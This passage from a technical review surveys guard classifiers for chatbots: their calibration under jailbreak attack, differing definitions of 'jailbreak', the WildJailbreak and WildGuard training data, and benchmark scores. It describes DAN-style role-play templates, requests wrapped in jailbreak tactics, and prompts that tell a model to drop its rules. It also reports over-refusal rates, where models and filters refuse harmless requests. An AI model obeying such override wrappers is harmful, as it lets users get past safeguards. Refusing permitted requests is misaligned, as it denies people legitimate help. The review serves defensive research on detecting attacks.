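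Some classifiers can do this. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested WildGuard, a guard from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data includes wrapped requests. It reached an F1 score of 92.8 on harmful requests that various attack methods had rewritten. The set seems to contain only harmful requests, so the score can't show whether WildGuard recognised the payloads or only the style of an attack. Still, the result suggests that guards miss payloads because of how they were trained, and that developers can largely fix this.

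Without such training, small differences in wording can change a guard's classification. When Liu and colleagues gave the original Llama Guard a single space as the prompt, it assigned "safe" a probability of 75.5%. The probability fell to 18.2% when the prompt was just the word "unsafe", which contains no request. Several hundred words of role-play instructions could plausibly change the classification too.

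Even a perfect category guard would pass the empty template. This does no harm by itself, since the user has not yet asked for anything, and a guard that reads the whole conversation can still catch the request when it comes. One reason to flag the template anyway is that it may already have weakened the chat model's tendency to refuse, leaving the guard as the only defence. Flagging it also alerts the developer to an attempted attack.

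### Judging the response instead

Another option is to let the prompt through and check the chat model's response, which usually contains much less of the template's text. Liu and colleagues compared prompt and response checks under attack. They tested nine open guard models, six of which can classify both prompts and responses.

Their main measure is calibration, or how well a guard's confidence matches its accuracy. If a guard is 90% confident in each of 100 verdicts, about 90 of them should be right. Calibration matters to any developer who sets a threshold on the guard's probability or sends doubtful cases to a person, because a guard that is confident when it is wrong will send the wrong cases.

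The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. Liu and colleagues sorted each guard's verdicts into 15 bins by confidence. For each bin they took the gap between average confidence and accuracy, then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more verdicts:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose a guard makes 80 verdicts with an average confidence of 95% and gets 60 right (75%). It makes another 20 with an average confidence of 65% and gets 13 right (65%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 points and zero, so the ECE is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 16 points. Liu and colleagues note that people usually regard an ECE above 10 points as poor.

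For the test under attack, they used 602 prompts and responses from HarmBench, a benchmark of attacks on chat models. Several attack methods produced the prompts, and the paper names two of them, GCG and AutoDAN. Both generate attacks automatically, so this is not a test of DAN prompts copied from forums, and the results apply to those only by analogy. The table compares the ECE on this set with the ECE on 239 plain HarmBench requests.

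| Guard | Plain harmful prompts | Attack prompts | Responses to attack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 68.1 | 69.3 | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 30.3 | 59.6 | 24.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.8 | 46.2 | 20.8 |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 50.5 | 40.4 | 21.5 |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | 59.4 | 54.4 | 12.1 |
| WildGuard | 6.3 | 34.9 | 13.1 |

All six guards were better calibrated on the responses than on the attack prompts, with an average ECE of 20.5 compared with 50.8. On the study's general benchmarks, the averages were nearly equal, at 22.4 for responses and 21.1 for prompts. Liu and colleagues suspect that attack prompts differ more from the guards' training data than the responses do. The same explanation would apply to role-play templates.

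The original Llama Guard and the two Aegis guards, which Nvidia built on it, were already badly calibrated on plain harmful requests (first column), and the attacks barely changed their error or even lowered it. The category list may be partly responsible, because none of Llama Guard's six categories covers the requests for copyrighted text in the plain set. The attacks seem to matter most for the other three guards, whose errors rose by 29 to 37 points, although the plain and attack sets don't contain exactly the same requests.

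Liu and colleagues describe most guards as overconfident, but overconfidence can explain at most 13.4 of WildGuard's 34.9 points of calibration error, because its F1 score of 92.8 means that at most 13.4% of its verdicts on the attack prompts were wrong. If the F1 score and the calibration error come from the same verdicts, most of the calibration error must come from correct verdicts whose confidence scores were too low.

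Simple corrections helped somewhat. Contextual calibration measures a guard's bias when the prompt is blank, then adjusts its probabilities to cancel that bias. This lowered the average error on attack prompts from 50.8 to 43.9 but raised the error of Aegis Guard Defensive from 40.4 to 54.5.

Checking the response doesn't fully remove the influence of the prompt either, because these guards take both as input. Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts and replaced every response with a single space. A blank response can't be harmful, but Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after the safe prompts and 16.4% after the unsafe ones, so its rating of the response partly reflected the prompt. In this test that led to needless flags, but a prompt that makes a request look innocent could cause a guard to miss a harmful response.

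Results also depend on which chat model wrote the response. Llama Guard 3's F1 score ranged from 60.0 on responses from Llama 2 to 91.2 on those from Starling, another open model. Each model's subset had only 33 to 69 responses, so some of the spread is due to chance.

Ordinary users get fewer false refusals when a guard checks responses instead of prompts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama Guard 3 increased the Llama 3 model's false refusals by 95% when it checked prompts, by 25% when it checked responses, and by 102% when it checked both. A chat model can often answer an alarming prompt safely, but it can't do so if a prompt filter blocks the prompt first.

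One earlier experiment seems to favour checking the prompt. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, trained a small classifier to find toxic exchanges in real chatbot traffic. It caught 83.5% of the jailbreak attempts when it read the user's prompt, 54.4% when it read only the response, and 82.8% when it read both. But because the labels describe the prompts, a classifier that passed a chatbot's harmless refusal of a jailbreak was marked wrong. *CourtGuard* (2026) identifies the same mismatch as a reason guards disagree with ToxicChat's labels.

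A response check can therefore be good at stopping harmful answers but still miss many attempted attacks. A developer who wants to detect those attempts needs a label for them.

### What counts as a jailbreak

ToxicChat was an early dataset with a separate jailbreak label. Lin and colleagues had four researchers annotate prompts from a public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot. During the first round, the annotators noticed users hiding attempts to get toxic output in harmless-looking text. They labeled these prompts separately, partly because they expected toxicity detectors to miss them.

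Meta, IBM and Alibaba later added jailbreak labels to their classifiers but defined "jailbreak" differently. The last column of the table applies each definition to a harmless request inside a DAN-style template, where the definitions give different results.

| Label | What it covers | Harmless request in a template |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, "jailbreaking" | Tricking a chatbot into producing toxic content | Not covered |
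| Prompt Guard 1, "jailbreak" | Explicit attempts to override the system prompt or the model's conditioning | Covered |
| Prompt Guard 2, "malicious" | Explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, harmful or not | Covered |
| Granite Guardian, "jailbreaking" | Manipulating an AI system into harmful, undesired or inappropriate output | Unclear |
| Qwen3Guard, "jailbreak" | The same wording as Prompt Guard 1 | Covered |

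Prompt Guard 2 comes closest to the attack column in the earlier table. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, Meta's model card for the smaller of the two versions, specifies that the verdict does not depend on whether the prompt is harmful or whether the attack is likely to work. The label "malicious" is therefore misleading, since even a request for a bread recipe gets it when placed inside a DAN prompt.

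IBM's Granite Guardian assigns its jailbreak label based on the output the user wants. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who is curious about the rules people commonly follow when choosing passwords. The prompt contains no role-play character and no attempt to override anything, so it would fall outside Meta's definition. Meta's example for Prompt Guard 1, in which a user asks the model to ignore its instructions and reveal its system prompt, contains no obvious harm. Two guards with a jailbreak label can therefore classify a large share of prompts differently.

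People find Granite Guardian's jailbreak label hard to apply. Three annotators labelled each example independently, and their agreement on jailbreaks was 0.725, the lowest for any prompt category. The others ranged from 0.817 for profanity to 0.894 for unethical behaviour. Shen and colleagues' labellers reached 0.925 on prompts from JailbreakHub, although the two studies may have used different measures. The difference makes sense, because a full template with a named character is easier to recognise than a question with a thin cover story, which could be sincere.

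Some researchers use jailbreak labels to look for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in outside text hijack an application. Prompt Guard 1 had a separate "injection" label, but *PromptShield* (2025) used the "jailbreak" label in its tests because Meta's developers had told its researchers that this label was closer to the usual meaning of prompt injection. Meta dropped the injection label from Prompt Guard 2 because it had proved too broad to be useful. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) similarly used Qwen3Guard's jailbreak label to look for injected instructions among texts that state people's opinions.

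Qwen3Guard lists its jailbreak label alongside its eight harm categories. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* applies the label only to prompts, which fits the idea that an attack is something a user does, and classifies responses by the harm they contain. The guard gives one overall verdict, so it reports a harmless request in a jailbreak template as a policy violation, as it does violence and self-harm. An application can treat such prompts less strictly only if it reads the category as well as the verdict.

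### The examples behind each label

ToxicChat has 10,166 prompts from two weeks in the spring of 2023. Lin and colleagues labelled 7.1% of them toxic and 1.75%, or about 178, jailbreaks. The jailbreak figure may be slightly low because, to save work, they used Perspective, Google's tool for scoring toxic comments, to set aside 4,668 prompts as almost certainly harmless, and these could have included a politely worded jailbreak template. But in a trial, this step missed only one of 48 toxic prompts, and the researchers also used GPT-4 to look for toxic prompts that annotators had missed.

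Meta trained Prompt Guard 1 on public collections of jailbreaks and injections, together with harmless web text, ordinary user prompts and instructions for language models. It also used synthetic injections and examples from red-teaming earlier versions of the classifier. The model is very small, with 86 million parameters, and labels prompts without needing a written policy.

Padhi and colleagues relied more on generated attacks. They started with human-labelled prompts from an Anthropic dataset, then had language models rewrite plainly harmful requests using 24 adversarial strategies. They also ran automated attacks against two families of chat models, and the resulting prompts could get past real safeguards. People labelled about 2,000 of the synthetic examples.

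Any such classifier also needs harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones, or it will learn the wrong cue. Padhi and colleagues generated ten types of harmless example, including figures of speech, questions about historical events and words with both violent and innocent meanings. Alibaba's team wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that Qwen3Guard would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. Both methods mainly train a guard to recognise harmless topics.

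Role-play needs different pairs, and the right pair depends on the label. For a harm label, the useful pair puts a harmful and a harmless request in the same template, as Wu and colleagues did with chat models. Under an attack label like Meta's, both of those prompts are attacks, so the useful pair instead contrasts a character who supposedly has no rules with an ordinary one, such as a wizard, a job interviewer or a villain in a story. A developer who trains one guard on both labels needs both kinds of pair.

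### How many attacks the labels catch

Most older toxicity tools flagged few of the jailbreaks in ToxicChat. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 10.5% of them as toxic, and Perspective flagged 1.2%. HateBERT, a model for detecting abusive language, flagged 60.5%, but only 6.3% of all the text it flagged was toxic. Lin and colleagues trained a small language model on six earlier toxicity datasets combined, and it flagged 5.1% of the jailbreaks. The same model trained on half of ToxicChat flagged 83.5%, and 75.9% of all the text it flagged was toxic.

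That is a large gain from only about 90 jailbreak examples, but the training and test halves came from a random split of the same two weeks of traffic, so near copies of one popular template could easily have ended up in both.

The next table covers classifiers with a separate jailbreak label. For Prompt Guard 1, the first three results come from Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M*, and the three at a fixed false positive rate come from the later model card for Prompt Guard 2.

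| Classifier | Test set | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | Held-out part of its own data | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | Separate English jailbreak set | 97.5% | 3.9% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | The same set with translated attacks | 91.5% | 5.3% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | Meta's later private benchmark | 21.2% | 1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Meta's later private benchmark | 97.5% | 1% |
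| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | Meta's later private benchmark | 88.7% | 1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | ToxicChat's jailbreaks | 100% | – |
| NemoGuard JailbreakDetect | JailbreakHub | 95.7% | 0.42% |

Meta observed that complex prompts that succeed against chat models, such as DAN, tend to be easier for Prompt Guard 1 to detect. The long instructions that obscure the payload from a category guard are what an attack classifier detects. When both defenses are in place, a prompt has to get past the chat model's training and the classifier, and text that helps it past one may make the other harder to get past.

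Prompt Guard 1 detected only 21.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, even though its area under the curve (AUC) on the same benchmark was 0.987. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt. Some harmless prompts scored so high that keeping false positives to 1% required a threshold higher than the scores of nearly four fifths of the attacks. For Prompt Guard 2, Meta used more training data and added a penalty for fitting too closely to the harmless training examples. The share of attacks detected at the same false positive rate rose to 97.5%.

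Granite Guardian's perfect score means little without a false positive rate, which Padhi and colleagues don't report for it. The 8-billion-parameter version, using its general definition of harm, caught 68% of harmful items across several benchmarks at a false positive rate of about 10%. Those rates may be higher or lower with the jailbreak definition.

JailbreakDetect, a separate classifier from NVIDIA, may have been trained on many of the JailbreakHub prompts used to test it. One of its training sets has 6,387 prompts, exactly the size of the first version of Shen and colleagues' collection, although NVIDIA lists the set under another dataset's name. The test figures would otherwise seem especially relevant, because JailbreakHub's ordinary prompts include so much role-play.

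Qwen3Guard's published F1 scores on English prompts are for the overall verdict, with no separate score for the jailbreak label. On ToxicChat, the largest version scored 82.8 when "controversial" verdicts counted as safe and 68.9 when they counted as unsafe.

### Harmless prompts flagged as attacks

A classifier with a false positive rate of 3.9% can still be wrong about most of the prompts it flags. If 1.75% of prompts are jailbreaks, as in ToxicChat, and the classifier catches 97.5% of them, only about 31% of its flags would be correct. With a false positive rate of 1%, about 63% would be correct. The share may be lower on real services, because ToxicChat's prompts come from a public demo of a new open chatbot, which probably attracted more people who wanted to test its limits.

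Long prompts make false positives more likely. Prompt Guard reads at most 512 tokens at a time, roughly 400 words of English, and Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* advises developers to split longer prompts and check each part. One flagged part is enough to flag the whole prompt. If each part had an independent 1% chance of a false positive, a harmless prompt in ten parts would have a 9.6% chance of being flagged. Someone who pastes in a long story or the rules of a role-playing game would therefore be wrongly flagged more often than someone who asks a short question.

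Meta's two model cards don't include a false positive rate specifically for harmless role-play. Meta doesn't describe the harmless prompts in its separate jailbreak test sets, so the rate for people who write fiction or play games with a chatbot could be higher or lower than 3.9%. The overall rate can also be low even when most of the errors fall on one group. If 5% of harmless prompts were role-play and the classifier flagged a fifth of those but no other harmless prompts, its overall false positive rate would be 1%.

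The correct label can also depend on the application. A bank's customer-service bot has instructions to act as the bank's assistant, so a user who tells it to become a pirate is trying to override those instructions, even if the aim is harmless. On a site for interactive fiction, the same message is normal use. Meta acknowledges this difference between applications and recommends that developers fine-tune Prompt Guard on prompts from their own application, or raise the threshold if they can't accept false positive rates of 3% to 5%.

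## WildGuard: turning users' jailbreak tactics into balanced training data

In 2024, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released two datasets that apply the same kinds of jailbreak tactics to harmful and harmless requests. WildJailbreak is for training chat models, and WildGuardMix is for training and testing a guard model called WildGuard. The tactics in both datasets come from real users, but language models wrote most of the prompts.

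### From chat logs to a pool of tactics

In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) started from two public logs of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They took the single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt or the response. They sent each prompt to Tulu 2, a small chat model with light safety training, and kept the prompt if Llama Guard classified the new response as harmful. This left about 16,850 prompts.

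The second filter was meant to remove plain harmful requests, which even a lightly trained model should refuse. It probably missed some, because a model trained on Tulu 2's data answered about a fifth of direct harmful requests in one of the paper's tests. Both filters also rely on older classifiers, so they could have removed a politely worded role-play with a polite but harmful answer.

The researchers then separated the request in each prompt from the tactics used to disguise it. They read about 200 prompts and defined 35 tactics by hand. For each prompt, GPT-4 then stated the underlying request in plain words, listed the tactics around it and defined any that were new. It found 105,438 uses of tactics, about six per prompt. Grouping similar definitions reduced these to 5,688 distinct tactics involving style, formatting, genre or invented context. Role-play is only one part of this mixture,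 and the main results don't report it separately, so they apply to requests combined with jailbreak tactics in general.

The same procedure found 510 distinct tactics in 666 templates from Shen and colleagues' DAN collection. The number of tactics per prompt was about the same in the chat logs, which look far more varied but also supplied 25 times as many prompts.

### The same tactics around harmful and harmless requests

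For WildJailbreak, GPT-4 wrote harmful requests in 13 risk categories. It also wrote harmless requests that look risky because they contain an alarming word or touch on a sensitive topic. Language models then rewrote requests of both kinds, using a few tactics drawn at random from the pool. Filters removed rewrites of harmful requests that had drifted off topic or were no longer harmful. The models wrote each wrapper for a particular request, whereas DAN is a fixed template with a slot for any request.

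| Type of prompt | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Wrapped | 82,728 | 78,706 |

Each of these 261,534 prompts comes with a target response, either a refusal if the prompt is harmful or a helpful answer if it is harmless. Harmful requests make up 51% of the wrapped prompts and 50% of the direct ones, so a wrapper is almost no help in predicting the right answer. Guard A from the earlier example, which flagged every template, would wrongly flag nearly half of the wrapped prompts.

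One of the harmless examples tells the model that it doesn't have to follow its earlier rules, then asks why left-handed people might face bias in some fields. This prompt meets the definition of an attack used by Meta's Prompt Guard 2, but WildJailbreak treats it as a question the model should answer.

### What happens without the harmless half

Jiang and colleagues tested the balance by training chat models on different parts of the data. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on about 300,000 general examples, with refusals removed, and 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak, 50,000 of each type. They then repeated the training with some types left out.

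The first three columns of results show how often the model gave a harmful answer, and the last two show how often it refused a harmless request.

| Safety data added | Harmful, direct | Harmful, DAN templates | Harmful, WildJailbreak wrapped | Harmless, direct | Harmless, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
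| Harmful only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| Direct only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Wrapped only | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Wrapped harmful only | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 54.8% |

The model trained only on harmful requests was the hardest to jailbreak with WildJailbreak's own prompts, but it refused more than half of the harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak tactics. A test with only direct harmless requests would barely have shown this over-refusal, since refusals of those requests rose only from 8.8% to 10.0%. The model trained only on direct requests still answered 57.5% of the harmful wrapped requests.

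More surprisingly, adding harmless examples, which teach a model to answer, cut the success rate of DAN templates from 36.7% to 14.0%. Among the models trained only on wrapped requests, it fell from 44.3% to 16.0%. One possible explanation is that a model trained with wrappers only around harmful requests can do well by recognising the generator's style, which DAN templates don't share. Wrapped harmless examples make that shortcut useless, so the model has to rely on the request itself. The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, and leaving out the harmless examples may also have changed the total amount of safety data.

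Including harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak prompts does not always prevent over-refusal. Wu and colleagues included them in their data, and over-refusal still rose sharply. But they used far fewer requests than WildGuard and no general data, and the two studies measured over-refusal on different prompts.

The safety training did little harm to the model's general ability. The model trained on all four types of safety data scored slightly higher on MT-Bench and slightly lower on AlpacaEval, both general benchmarks, than the model trained without safety data.

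### WildGuard and its training set

Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) used the same method to train a guard model, WildGuard. They trained Mistral 7B, an open language model, to answer three yes-or-no questions about a conversation: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. The refusal question is separate because a response can be harmless and still be a mistake, as when a chatbot refuses to explain how to "kill" a computer process. Unlike Llama Guard, WildGuard takes no written policy as input and doesn't name the category of harm.

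The training set, WildGuardTrain, has 86,759 items. Some are prompts alone and others are prompts with a response, so the same prompt can appear more than once.

| Source | Items with a harmful prompt | Items with a harmless prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, wrapped | 20,267 | 20,089 | 40,356 |
| Generated, direct | 22,575 | 8,948 | 31,523 |
| Existing datasets written by people | 2,130 | 7,361 | 9,491 |
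| Generated to cover difficult responses | Some | Most | 3,501 |
| Real chat logs | 944 | 944 | 1,888 |

The wrapped prompts are again almost evenly split. The set has both a refusal and a compliant answer for 8,828 of them and for 8,993 direct prompts, so the guard can't predict from the prompt alone whether the response is a refusal.

Only 2.2% of WildGuard's training data consists of prompts that users typed into a chatbot. Their labels come from OpenAI's moderation tool, which did very badly on requests wrapped in jailbreaks in the paper's test, so some of the 944 prompts labeled harmless may be jailbreaks it missed. GPT-4 checked the labels for the generated data. On a sample of 500 items, it agreed with the majority of human annotators 92% of the time on prompt harm, 95% on refusals and 82% on response harm.

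### How far the test labels can be trusted

WildGuardTest, the matching test set, starts from 1,725 generated prompts, some wrapped in jailbreak tactics and some direct, each with a response. Rao and colleagues recruited annotators on Prolific, a site for paid research tasks. Three people answered the three questions about each item, and the majority answer became the label. Annotators could choose "unsure", and the researchers dropped items on which no two people agreed. They then ran GPT-4 on the whole set and inspected every item where its output differed from the human label.

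Fleiss' kappa was 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.72 for refusals and 0.50 for response harm. Kappa compares the observed agreement between pairs of annotators, P, with the agreement expected by chance, C:

kappa = (P − C) / (1 − C)

About 46% of the test prompts are harmful, so two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time (0.46² + 0.54² ≈ 0.50). A kappa of 0.55 then means that two annotators agreed on about 78% of the prompts on average. When three annotators split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so 78% agreement means that about two thirds of the labels were unanimous and about one third rest on a split vote.

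Annotator disagreement puts a rough ceiling on scores. If the three annotators are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, each must be right about 87% of the time for any two to agree 78% of the time. Their majority vote would then be right about 95% of the time, so a perfect guard would get an F1 of about 95 against these labels.

The real ceiling could be higher, because the researchers' final inspection should have corrected some mistakes. It could also be lower, because annotators probably disagree mostly on ambiguous prompts, where they may make the same mistake or where no answer is clearly right. The inspection also favours guards that agree with GPT-4, since it covered only labels that differed from GPT-4's. These guards include WildGuard, because GPT-4 helped write and label its training data. Differences of a point or two between good guards are therefore weak evidence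 that one is better.

Recognising a jailbreak seems much easier than judging harm, since the people who labelled JailbreakHub's prompts agreed far more often. Clearer definitions of harm might help, but *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026), a review of safety taxonomies, found names and counts for WildGuard's categories but no published definitions. *CourtGuard* traces many of its disagreements with WildGuard's labels to differing ideas of harm, harmless prompts with sensitive wording, and responses that refuse and then comply.

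*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on another guard, reviewed 1,420 of that guard's errors on English benchmarks and attributed 51.5% of them to wrong labels. Among harmful prompts that the guard had supposedly missed, the figure was 77%. The review judged labels by the guard's own policy, so some "wrong" labels may reflect a stricter policy.

Later users of the data can also undo its balance. *Trust The Typical* (2026) tests detectors on WildGuardMix but counts every wrapped prompt as harmful, whatever its label, and takes its safe prompts from ordinary instruction datasets. A detector that recognises only wrappers would do well on the wrapped prompts in this test, even though WildGuardMix included harmless wrapped prompts to prevent that.

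### Scores on wrapped and direct requests

The table gives F1 scores on WildGuardTest. Both the wrapped and the direct groups contain harmful and harmless requests.

| Classifier | Prompts, wrapped | Prompts, direct | Responses to wrapped requests | Responses to direct requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation tool | 6.8 | 16.3 | 14.7 | 18.8 |
| Llama Guard | 32.6 | 70.5 | 25.8 | 66.7 |
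| Llama Guard 2 | 46.1 | 85.6 | 47.9 | 78.2 |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 74.5 | 82.0 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 67.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.6 | 93.4 | 73.6 | 81.3 |
| WildGuard | 85.5 | 91.7 | 68.4 | 81.5 |

Llama Guard's F1 score of 32.6 on wrapped prompts means that it missed most of the harmful ones. If every prompt it flagged was harmful, it caught about 20% of the harmful prompts. If about 46% of the wrapped prompts were harmful and its flags were no better than random, it caught about 25%. With that same share of harmful prompts, flagging every prompt would have scored about 63.

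Comparing scores within a row is safer than comparing rows, because WildGuard's categories include misinformation and copyright, which the original Llama Guard's six don't cover, and this lowers Llama Guard's scores throughout. But the wrapped prompts are rewritten direct requests from the same categories, so the narrower policy can't easily explain Llama Guard's 38-point drop. This supports the earlier prediction that a guard trained on harm categories will miss a payload surrounded by other text. Part of the drop may occur because rewriting can also make a request vaguer, and GPT-4's score fell too, by 12 points.

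WildGuard fell by only 6 points and beat GPT-4 on wrapped prompts, though GPT-4 remained slightly better on direct ones. WildGuard had the advantage of training on prompts from the same generator as the test prompts, with labels based on the same idea of harm.

### What this means for checking responses

On WildGuardTest, every classifier in the table scored lower on responses to wrapped requests than on responses to direct ones, and Llama Guard fell from 66.7 to 25.8. Checking the response to an attack instead of the prompt, which Liu and colleagues' calibration results favoured, as described earlier, therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

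The response scores look worse than they are because only 17% of the responses in the test are harmful, compared with 46% of the prompts, and a high F1 is harder to reach when harmful examples are rarer. A classifier that flagged every response would score about 29. Llama Guard 2's score of 47.9 on responses to wrapped prompts is therefore better than its 46.1 on the prompts themselves, because it is well above what flagging everything would score, while the prompt score is well below. Checking the response still helps, but only with a guard that can handle responses to jailbreaks.

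A response guard can fail by relying too heavily on the prompt. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) tested for this in *HaloGuard 2.0* with 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but only one turned harmful partway through. The first version of their guard flagged the harmful response and passed the safe one in just 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%, and it typically flagged a harmful response 40 tokens before the harm began. In its training data, almost every harmful response was harmful from the first word, so the guard could usually classify a response correctly from the prompt alone.

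To fix this, Lenin and colleagues trained a copy of the guard on safe and harmful responses to the same prompts, a contrast like the one WildJailbreak uses for prompts, and then averaged the copy's weights with the original's. This raised the F1 score on WildGuardTest's responses from 58.9 to 71.9. The gain could be smaller on fresh data, because the new training data came partly from the guard's errors on benchmarks that included WildGuardTest.

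### How much the wrapped examples contribute

Rao and colleagues retrained WildGuard several times, leaving out one source of data each time.

| Training data | Wrapped prompts | All WildGuardTest prompts | Average on five public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 85.5 | 88.9 | 86.1 |
| Without generated wrapped data | 77.1 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| Without generated direct data | 85.7 | 89.8 | 83.6 |
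| Without real chat logs | 84.6 | 88.7 | 83.9 |
| Without existing human-written data | 84.5 | 86.8 | 84.8 |

Removing the wrapped data caused the largest drop in the score on wrapped prompts, 8.4 points. That data made up almost half of the training set, so some of the drop may come from having fewer examples. The score on responses to wrapped requests fell only slightly, from 68.4 to 67.8.

Even without this data, WildGuard scored 31 points above Llama Guard 2 on wrapped prompts, so most of its lead must come from something else, such as training on the same kinds of harm as the test. Each version left out only one source, so every version was still trained on generated prompts much like those in the test. These experiments also remove harmful and harmless wrapped prompts together, so they can't isolate the effect of the harmless ones. The evidence that those matter comes from the chat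 models.

### WildGuard as a filter

Rao and colleagues also tested several guards as filters on Tulu 2's prompts and responses. If a guard flagged either, the user got a refusal. The test used WildJailbreak's evaluation set of 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless wrapped requests, and GPT-4 judged whether each final response was a refusal.

| Filter around Tulu 2 | Attack success rate | Harmless wrapped requests refused |
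|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 12.4% | 16.0% |
| MD-Judge | 25.7% | 4.4% |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | 32.7% | 3.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1% | 0.8% |

Llama Guard 2 rarely blocked a harmless request but let most of the attacks through. Aegis Guard Defensive stopped many more attacks but refused about one harmless request in six. WildGuard did best on both measures. It refused only one of 250 harmless requests (0.4%), though with a sample that small the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2%.

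Safety training worked about as well as the filter. Tulu 2 trained on WildJailbreak had an attack success rate of 2.3% with no filter and refused 1.2% of harmless requests. Adding WildGuard lowered the attack success rate to 0.7% and raised refusals of harmless requests to 1.7%. A developer who can't retrain a chat model can therefore get much of the same protection from a separate filter, at least against these attacks.

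### Does success carry over to other prompts?

The filter test used new prompts, but they came from the same generator as WildGuard's training data. The chat model experiment suggests how much this matters. After training on all four types of data, the model gave harmful answers to 1.7% of WildJailbreak's own wrapped requests and 14.0% of those in DAN templates. The training clearly carried over to DAN, since the DAN rate was 66.0% without any safety data. But a developer who looked only at the 1.7% figure would have underestimated the risk from DAN by a factor of eight.

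Training on WildJailbreak also generalized better than training on older data. A model trained on other public safety datasets, including Shen and colleagues' DAN collection, still gave harmful answers to 27.3% of the DAN prompts. Variety in the training data may matter more than including the templates themselves, although the older datasets also had weaker target responses.

Removing the 1,888 real prompts from WildGuard's training set lowered its F1 score by 10.3 points on ToxicChat's real user prompts, but by only 0.9 on WildGuardTest's wrapped prompts. A developer relying on WildGuardTest could have dropped the real prompts as nearly useless. The five other public prompt benchmarks barely test jailbreak detection, since only ToxicChat contains any wrapped prompts, and it has 91.

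### Guards that have overtaken WildGuard

More recent guards have passed WildGuard on its own test, though mostly on responses. In the table, Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts count as unsafe.

| Guard | Prompt harm, F1 | Response harm, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B (2024) | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B (2025) | 73.0 | 66.4 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen, 7B (2025) | 88.1 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 4B (2025) | 85.6 | 79.5 |
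| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8B (2025) | 88.9 | 78.9 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, 20B (2025) | – | 80.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, 4B (2026) | – | 77.6 |
| Shieldstral, 3B (2026) | – | 80.4 |
| HaloGuard 1.0, 0.8B (2026) | 95.9 | – |
| HaloGuard 1.0, 4B (2026) | 96.2 | – |
| HaloGuard 2.0, 0.8B (2026) | – | 71.9 |

WildGuard held up well at classifying prompts until HaloGuard 1.0. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows its largest model only tying with WildGuard on this task. HaloGuard's training data pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topic, and includes handmade examples of personas and fictional settings. HaloGuard scores slightly above 95, the rough ceiling implied by annotators' agreement. The labels may be cleaner than that agreement suggests, or HaloGuard may have learned patterns specific to the benchmarks, since its developers used some benchmark material to build the training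 set.

There is more room for improvement in classifying responses, where several newer guards lead WildGuard by 4 or 5 points. One is Mistral's Shieldstral. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) dealt with unreliable labels by rechecking public safety datasets with a language model and removing the examples where its label differed from the original.

These totals mix wrapped and direct requests, so they don't show which guard is best against jailbreaks. *RealGuard* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for wrapped prompts separately, pooling 3,095 from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and WildJailbreak. Its 3-billion-parameter guard reached an F1 of 94.05, and an earlier guard, GuardReasoner, reached 93.97. But most of those prompts must come from WildJailbreak, because the other two sets have fewer than 900 wrapped prompts between them. If WildJailbreak's evaluation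 set kept its original mix of 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless requests, a guard that flagged every prompt would get an F1 of about 94 on that set.

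## Constitutional Classifiers: training a filter on generated attacks

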